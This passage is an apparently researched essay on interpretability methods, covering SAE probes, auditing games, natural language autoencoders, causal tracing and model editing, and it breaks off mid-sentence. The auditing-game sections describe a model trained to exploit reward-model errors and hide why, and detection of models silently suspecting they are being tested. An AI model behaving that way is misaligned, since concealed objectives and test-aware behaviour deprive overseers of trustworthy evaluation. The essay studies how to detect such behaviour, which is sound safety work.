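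Orgad and colleagues include this comparison in a checklist for researchers. A method should outperform standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and should still do so when the random seed or the details of the setting change. Its effects should be specific, and it shouldn't make the model's other abilities worse. Suppose switching off an SAE feature cuts the rate at which a chatbot recommends drug doses from 40% to 10%. The method would still fall short if adding one sentence to the system prompt cut the rate to 8%, or if switching off the feature also lowered the model's score on biology questions from 80% to 65%.

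Orgad and colleagues don't expect every study to have an immediate use but, like Barez and colleagues, they complain that many papers don't compare interpretability methods with simpler ones on useful tasks. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

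Sharkey and colleagues also define understanding a network in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other goals. Researchers have now tested several methods on both prediction and other goals. Because most of these tests involve tools that only read a model, and so can't damage its other abilities, the main question is whether those tools beat simpler methods.

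### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on probing, a task where the researchers had reason to expect good results. If a few SAE features match the concept a probe is meant to detect, a probe restricted to those features should need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they ran the prompts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on this activation: logistic regression (a linear classifier), regression on the activation's principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes,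 they kept the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those features.

Kantamneni and colleagues then simulated two researchers. One chooses among the five ordinary methods, while the other can also choose an SAE probe. Each picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data and is scored by that method's AUROC on separate test data. If SAE probes were better on even a minority of tasks, and the validation data showed it, the second researcher would score higher overall.

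The second researcher can also do worse. Suppose that on one task logistic regression has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the SAE probe 0.88, but noise in the validation data makes the SAE probe score higher one time in four. The first researcher gets 0.90 and the second averages 0.895. Choosing the method by test score would hide this loss, because an extra option could then never lower the result.

| Condition | What varied | Result of adding SAE probes |
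|---|---|---|
| Normal | nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95% of examples positive | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Shifted test data | 8 tasks with altered test prompts | often worse than logistic regression |

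In the last two conditions, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Some of the shifted prompts were translated into other languages, and some had cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes may have failed on shifted prompts because some of their features were unrelated to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this on three tasks by having a language model rank eight features by the relevance of their descriptions. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", the highest-ranked feature was about mentions of living rooms and the lowest-ranked was about materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the highest-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, but the researchers concluded that the third task needed all eight.

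In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published negative results on a task closer to real use, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreak text, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text, for example with a request to count the words in it. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that weren't in the training data.

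An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had been trained on general text, and further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation also did much worse than one trained on the original activation. This suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the information about harmful intent, in which case a better choice of features couldn't have recovered it.

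These studies aren't fully independent. They share two authors, and both rely mainly on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from the same release, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another group. A linear probe also has the advantage of learning from labels, while an SAE learns its features without information about the task. But the SAE probes used the same labels to choose and weight their features, and the largest gap appeared on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had thought the SAE might do better.

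### Are SAEs better for discovery?

Smith and colleagues moved effort away from basic SAE research, but they still recommend SAEs for investigating mysterious failures. They do so because an SAE gives researchers a list of features to look through, while a probe can find only what someone has thought to label. In their study, they used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They then cleaned the data, which may have kept the linear probes from relying on formatting, so the final comparison doesn't reflect the SAE's contribution.

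SAEs are useful for finding problems in datasets, but other methods can find them too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find accidental patterns and poor-quality datasets, then got similar results with simpler methods. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

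Needing labels may also be less of a drawback than it seems. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, rather than an equal number of positives and negatives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and someone still has to find the first positive example. To test whether a tool helps find it, researchers need a task in which the investigator doesn't know what to look for.

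### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have an unusual behaviour or goal and to hide it. Investigators who don't know what it is then try to find out, some with a particular tool and some without. The tool's uplift is the difference between their success rates, so if 30% of investigations succeed with the tool and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The game resembles the search for planted triggers in image classifiers, but the investigators have no list of options and have to decide what to look into.

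*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced the best-known target. One version, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, tries to exploit errors in its reward model, the model that scores its answers during training. Researchers first trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To succeed, an investigator must discover that the model knows it is exploiting reward-model errors, not just notice that it puts chocolate in every recipe.

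Tools had helped investigators win this game before, but largely by leading them to the training data. Bricken and colleagues found that automated investigators could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If so, SAEs should be tested against ordinary search.

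*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites this game along with two others in which tools of the same kind clearly helped. One is AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) use to evaluate auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. In the other, the investigator has to extract a secret from the model.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces text directly from an activation (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to contain enough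 information to rebuild the activation. NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The verbalizer initially wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries in which another model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The plausible style of NLA explanations comes partly from these summaries and isn't evidence of faithfulness. NLAs also make false claims about the text the model has read, such as invented quotations, and did so about as often at the end of training as at the start. Their claims are more reliable when they describe broad themes rather than details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

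Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the reward-model game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained both the NLA and a competing SAE on general text without the invented documents. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that without access to the training data, the investigator won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found text that described this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

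The NLA's advantage depended on what else the investigator could use. When the investigator could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately, so search alone did well and the NLA didn't help. When it could search all the training data, it did worse, because it expected the problem to come from later training and mostly looked there. An NLA raised its success rate in that condition. NLAs made investigators more likely to link odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

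At least 85% of investigations with an NLA but no training data still failed, even though two choices may have made the task easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer near the middle of the model because earlier research had found a reward-model feature there. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. The team also changed an earlier study's grading rules to accept evidence from inside the model as well as from its training data. This is reasonable because an investigator without the data could hardly succeed otherwise, but the success rates aren't comparable with earlier ones.

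The result also doesn't show that the winning text came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictional study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could add its own inferences. A useful negative control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still wrote about reward-model bias, the text would be coming at least partly from the verbalizer. Such text might still help an investigator win, but it would be a poor guide to which activations to change.

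### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Auditing games use behaviours that researchers have implanted, but Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test the tools on behaviours that nobody had planned. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on NLAs.

Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second language model picks out surprising behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function randomNum(max, min), which returns a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min. With 10 and 2 as inputs, the range is 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the inputs a and b, so the original names had misled it.

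Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the rate moved by 50 points or more and false if it moved by 15 or less, and left out anything in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigating model had selected those edits for testing.

A separate model, the predictor, then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has only the conversation. In the other conditions, it can also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) up to five times. It can't edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

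| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool gave better results than just reading the conversation, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. More tool calls, more token positions and automated tuning of the instructions didn't help. The tools also gave no improvement when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

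The tools did affect the predictor's estimates. In one case, Gemma had to call a function for a streaming site, and the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", the name of a famous streamer but also the default value of another function in the prompt. The predictor initially put the probability that changing this default would matter at 0.56. It did matter, but after reading the NLA's text, which was about famous streamers, the predictor lowered its estimate to 0.32. In other cases the NLA corrected a wrong guess, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

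The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's output stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the predictions made from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001, because most of that information was already visible there.

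Training did better than the interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on claims about their own behaviour, and both improved to within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so the improvement wasn't a sign of self-knowledge.

### Implanted and natural behaviours

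Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeed in auditing games because narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an investigator can look at which concepts are active just before the model answers and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. The randomNum error leaves no such trace. Its cause is in the prompt along with many harmless details, and the investigator has to work out which detail matters.

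The size of the uplift may also depend on how researchers implanted the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues cite *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) as finding that results can vary significantly with the training method. If so, an uplift measured on one model partly reflects how that model was trained, and researchers should test each tool on several models trained in different ways to have the same hidden behaviour.

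The conflicting results could be due to the difference between implanted and natural behaviours, but the two tests also set different tasks. Investigators in the reward-model game have to come up with the hidden motive themselves, while predictors in CHIVE judge a specific hypothesis they are given, with the whole conversation as evidence. To separate these explanations, researchers could run CHIVE's prediction task on models with implanted behaviours. If the tools helped there, the results probably conflict because of how the behaviours arose.

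An NLA seems to have helped researchers find a likely cause of at least one naturally occurring fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, as though the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

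Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler way to get the same idea. They described this fault and three other cases from the NLA paper, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at each cause. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 out of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included hints. The guesses also need checking, as NLA explanations do.

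Interpretability tools would be most valuable where nobody can check the cause by editing the prompt, such as when a model suspects that it is in a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all of them. These results suggest that the measurement tracks something real, but the researchers didn't compare NLAs with a linear probe or with asking the model afterwards, and they accept that either might also detect the suspicion. Those two methods are worth trying first because they need less compute than an NLA, which generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads.

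## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Probes, SAEs and NLAs only read a model. Someone who wants to correct a false or outdated fact has to change the model's weights, and there may be billions of them. The obvious plan is to find where the model stores the fact and edit the weights there. This assumes that the best place to edit a fact is where an interpretability method finds it. Researchers can test this by making the same edit elsewhere and comparing the results.

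### Causal tracing

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues based a widely used editing method on this plan. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the second input is a noisy copy of the first. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
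2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy).

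If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every token and layer gives a map of where the activations carry information about the fact.

Restoring a single layer usually has little effect, so researchers restore 5 or 10 neighbouring layers at a time. This locates the fact less precisely and skews the scores near the ends of the network. With a window of 10, the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4 that is unrelated to where the fact is stored.

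Averaged over many facts, the effects in MLPs were largest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore edited MLP weights in those layers.

### A rank-one edit and three ways to score it

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing model components, describes a common view of the MLP as a memory. In this view, the MLP's first weight matrix detects patterns in the activation, and its second writes the associated information to the residual stream. If k is the MLP's hidden activation at the last token of the subject and W is the second matrix, the MLP writes Wk.

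Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, changes what the MLP writes for one subject. It first uses gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces W with

W_new = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

The matrix C records how the hidden activations vary together across a large body of text. Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as intended. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

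C reduces the edit's effect on other subjects. Suppose k = (1, 0) and another subject has the hidden activation (0.6, 0.8). If we used u = k, the other subject's output would shift by 0.6 of the correction v* − Wk. With C, if both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, u is proportional to (1, −0.5), and the shift falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the correction.

Hase and colleagues score an edit in three ways, each on a scale where 1 is best. Here p and p* are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. The example, with made-up probabilities, changes the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

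| Score | Prompt | Formula | p → p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | the one used for the edit | (p* − p) / (1 − p) | 0.02 → 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | the same fact in other words | (p* − p) / (1 − p) | 0.02 → 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Neighbourhood | a similar subject, such as another Spanish university | 1 − \|p* − p\| / (0.5 + \|p − 0.5\|) | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.92 |

The first score measures whether the edit worked at all, the second whether it generalises, and the third whether it leaves other facts alone.

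### Tracing effects barely predict edit success

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing effects with edit success using averages over many facts, so Hase and colleagues compared them for each fact individually. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time at nine depths. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that Meng and colleagues' methods edit.

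The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects. They should have worked better if tracing showed where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicted the rewrite score across all edits. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Knowing where a fact seemed to be stored therefore barely improved the prediction once the edited layer was taken into account.

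One possible reason is that tracing restores a true answer on a noisy input, while the edit writes a false answer for a clean input. So Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, some closer to tracing. They used four editing methods: ROME; MEMIT, a variant that spreads the edit over five layers; and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how much each weight could change.

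| Editing task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from adding tracing (percentage points of variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | give a false answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | give the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | give the true answer even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

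Fact forcing, which has the same input and target as causal tracing, showed the clearest relationship between tracing results and editing success. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's trace. The results for fact erasure are the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should be especially helpful for removing it.

Tracing can still be useful despite these results. It helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits the output at that token than at others. But that advantage is an average across many facts. When Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect only at that token, it still had no positive correlation with the success of individual edits at any layer.

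### Were the edits too successful to compare?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. If nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation for tracing to predict, so the null result might be a ceiling effect.

The ceiling does explain the figure of 94.7%. The regression errors in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the rewrite scores. Since the scores averaged above 0.96 at every other layer, they could vary that much only if edits at the last layer scored close to zero. Almost all of the variance explained by the choice of layer therefore comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. The figure is good evidence against editing the last layer, but little evidence about whether layer 6 is better than layer 17.

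We can check whether the ceiling also explains the null result by looking at scores with more room to vary. This table gives ROME's results on error injection. The overall score is the average of the other three scores.

| Score | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing | Share of the remaining variance that tracing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 94.8% | about 2% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 30.3% | about 3% |
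| Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 1.5% | about 0.5% |
| Overall | 62.0% | 62.9% | about 2% |

The paraphrase score still varied a great deal among edits at the same layer, but tracing effects predicted hardly any of that variation. Even the small gains in explained variance don't show that it helps to edit where tracing effects are large, because the combined regression fits a separate slope for each layer, and a negative relationship raises the explained variance as much as a positive one. For the overall score, the relationship was somewhat negative at most layers.

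Hase and colleagues also tested whether the link between tracing and editing was weak because most facts are so spread out that any layer stores part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and adding tracing raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%. The main result also held for a second dataset, for a second model (GPT2-XL), and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. The ceiling inflated the headline figure for the choice of layer, but it doesn't explain the weak link between tracing and editing.

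Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An override could happen because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 3 adds 4 to the logit for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 10 add 9 to the logit for "Rome". If those are the only two candidates, the probability of "Rome" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993. The edit scores almost perfectly, even though layer 3 still adds 4 to the logit for "Seattle".

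The three scores depend only on the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish this from an edit that removed the original fact. Someone correcting an outdated fact can mostly ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal to someone who has promised to delete a person's address.

### Edits at random attention heads

In many studies, researchers reason in the other direction. They edit the location they found, see the expected change in behaviour, and count this as evidence that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strong this evidence is.

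They started from an earlier study of truthfulness, in which researchers had trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to tell true answers from false ones. Those researchers selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To steer the model, they added the difference between each selected head's average activations for true and false answers at that head. The model's answers became more truthful and remained informative.

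As a first control, Wang and Veitch steered 16 randomly chosen heads in the same way, and repeated this with 16 different draws. The selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

But the steering vectors came from the same activations that Wang and Veitch had used to select the heads. A head whose activations don't separate true from false answers will give a noisy vector, so steering it may fail even if a better vector would have worked. They therefore looked for the best possible intervention at each location. With W_h as head h's part of the layer's output matrix and o as the outputs of all the heads in that layer, their intervention adds

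(a·o) Σ W_h b_h

to the residual stream. They trained a and b on pairs of answers so that true answers became more likely relative to false ones, and set b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set.

With these optimised interventions, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices in every layer. But the random sets of heads often did just as well, including sets that had seemed useless before, so the selected heads' success doesn't strengthen the evidence for the location.

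Intervening on sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also optimised interventions on single heads, using 24 chosen at random. Interventions on five of these heads matched the best results, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

These locations are less random than they seem, because the training confined b to the chosen heads but not a. The strength of the intervention, a·o, can depend on the outputs of every head in the layer, so an intervention that writes through a random head can still use information from the other 31. The experiments also cover only one model and one behaviour, and truthfulness may be easier to influence from many places than a single fact is.

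The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than by the text it writes. They may therefore have some special connection with truthfulness, but it doesn't make them better places to steer what the model writes.

### How much a successful edit proves

A successful edit supports a claimed location only to the extent that the same edit would have failed elsewhere. Suppose an edit works 97% of the time at the right location. If it also works at 95% of random locations, a success raises the odds that the claimed location is right by a factor of only about 1.02 (0.97/0.95). If it works at 5% of random locations, the factor is about 19. Researchers can't tell how strongly a success supports the claim without also testing the edit at random locations.

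In the single-head experiment, edits worked at 5 of 24 random heads, or about 21%. Even if an edit at the right head always succeeded, a success would multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most about 5. If the 24 heads were representative, edits would work as well at about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads.

The control also has to be as well optimised as the edit at the claimed location. Wang and Veitch's first comparison included random heads but was still misleading, because the method for choosing the steering vector favoured the selected heads.

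These criticisms apply to edits that add or redirect behaviour, but a researcher who wants to remove a capability can test the planned removal directly. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose outputs they could set to zero to damage one capability, such as arithmetic or writing code, without damaging others. They removed many different sets of heads, rather than one head at a time, measured accuracy after each removal, and estimated each head's contribution by regression. The regression assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

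Bair and colleagues found that removing as few as five heads lowered performance on the target capability by up to 60% while largely preserving unrelated capabilities. Someone who wants to disable a capability could use this result, but it doesn't show that those five heads are a good place to add or improve one. They also aren't the whole mechanism, since the model did poorly when the researchers kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others.

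### Testing the weights instead of the activations

Causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, perhaps partly because restoring an activation also restores everything that earlier layers have put into it. A large tracing effect at layer 12 could therefore mean that layer 12 retrieves the fact, or only that it passes on what an earlier layer retrieved. Editing layer 12's weights might work only if layer 12 itself retrieves the fact.

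Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this problem by moving weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran the original model, which had never seen these facts, with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at selected tokens. If the model could now complete a fact, those weights were enough to supply it.

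Swapping in the fine-tuned weights at two places, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Swapping them in everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. In some cases, either place was enough by itself. The models therefore seem able to retrieve a new fact in two ways, either by adding it to the activations while processing the name or by looking it up just before answering. In the Gemma and Llama models, the second way depended mainly on MLPs and attention output matrices in the later layers.

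If a model has two routes to a fact and either is enough to recall it, an edit that blocks only one might leave the fact available. This is a prediction, because Nief and colleagues didn't test any edits. They studied facts learned in fine-tuning, most of them from templated sentences, and models may store facts from their original training differently.

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, used both kinds of test to choose where to edit. They wanted to remove personal facts about certain people from a model that takes images and text, while keeping its ability to describe pictures correctly. They ran causal tracing by swapping one person's photograph for another's, and found the largest MLP effects in layers 7 to 12. They then moved weights from a model that had information about the people into one that didn't. For MLP weights, the gain per layer was largest in layers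 8 to 15. MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what MLP and attention weights restored together, and attention weights alone restored 58%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so part of the information was available through either kind of weight.

Ko and colleagues then trained the model to forget, changing only the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects. In Qwen2.5-VL, correct answers fell from 84% to 36% for the people to be forgotten and from 83.4% to 74.9% for other people. With the same forgetting objective alone, they fell to 60% and 73.5%. This is the best sign so far that choosing a location can reduce side effects. However, their method also trained the model to keep its old answers to questions about clothing and other visible details, so the comparison changes two things at once. Ko and colleagues report that restricting the layers reduced side effects even without this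 extra training. Confining the same training to an equal number of randomly chosen MLP layers would show whether the benefit comes from these particular layers or from changing fewer weights.

### Knowledge planted in known weights

None of these studies can check whether an edit was made where the fact is stored, because nobody knows where that is. Comparing the result with a second interpretability method would show only whether the two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the facts would be stored before the model learned them.

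The researchers continued training two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and documents about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise enough of the details.

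The task was to make the model forget one type of detail, such as email addresses, for people in three of the groups and keep another type for people in the other three. Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods with one that had been told the answer:

- AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT, and edits MLP matrices in early-to-middle layers while trying to protect other knowledge.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the information to forget and the information to keep pull the weights in different directions.
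- SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely.
- OracleGrad can change only the weights that Boglioni and colleagues had assigned to the three groups to be forgotten. Within these, it uses a simple objective that makes unwanted answers less likely and wanted ones more likely.

They scored each weight by how much it had changed, and measured localization precision as the AUROC for telling the right weights from the others using that score. They also scored the changes in several other ways, such as by whether a weight moved back towards its value before the model learned the facts, and reported each method's best result. These are the results for email addresses in the larger model. Recall is the share of an answer's tokens that the model gets right, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

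| Method | Localization precision | Recall of details to forget | Recall of details to keep | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

MemFlex matched OracleGrad on all three output measures, even though it changed the right weights no more than the wrong ones. Its less visible drawback was that the probability the model gave to the details it was meant to keep fell to almost zero, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad. SimNPO greatly reduced the larger model's MMLU score for all four types of detail, but reduced the smaller model's score by only 1 to 3 points.

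Boglioni and colleagues then checked whether the details were really gone. They trained each model a little further on questions about other people and counted how many of 100 forgotten email addresses reappeared. Many came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as OracleGrad did, despite its low localization precision. Changing the right weights may therefore help make forgetting last, but it isn't always necessary.

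The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence against these methods than they seem. The assigned weights are scattered at random, so every layer and every matrix contains about the same share of them, and a method that picks the best layer or matrix has no right answer. Methods in ROME's family have a further disadvantage because a rank-one edit changes each weight by the product of a row value and a column value, which can't match a random scatter. The benchmark therefore shows that these methods don't find individual weights, but not that they would choose the wrong layer for a fact that a model had learned through ordinary training.

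OracleGrad is precise by design, because it can't change any weight outside the right set. Its good results on the other measures could come from changing the right weights or from changing fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues don't report a control that confines the same objective to a random set of weights of the same size, which would separate these explanations. OracleGrad also benefits because the people to forget and the people to remember have separate weights, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

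Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store knowledge in any small set of weights. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to particular weights or modules during training, so that anyone who later needs to remove it knows where to look.

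## Does a direction that detects a concept also control it?

Editing weights changes a model permanently. Steering is easier to try and to undo, because it leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·d,

where h is the activation, d is a direction and a is the strength of the push. Researchers often take d to be the weight vector w of a linear probe, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. If w is the best direction for detecting a concept, it seems natural that adding w should produce more of it. The main alternative needs no trained classifier. It is the difference in means,

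d = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it).

These two directions can be very different, even when both detect the concept well.

### Shared noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal s plus noise n, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the noise:

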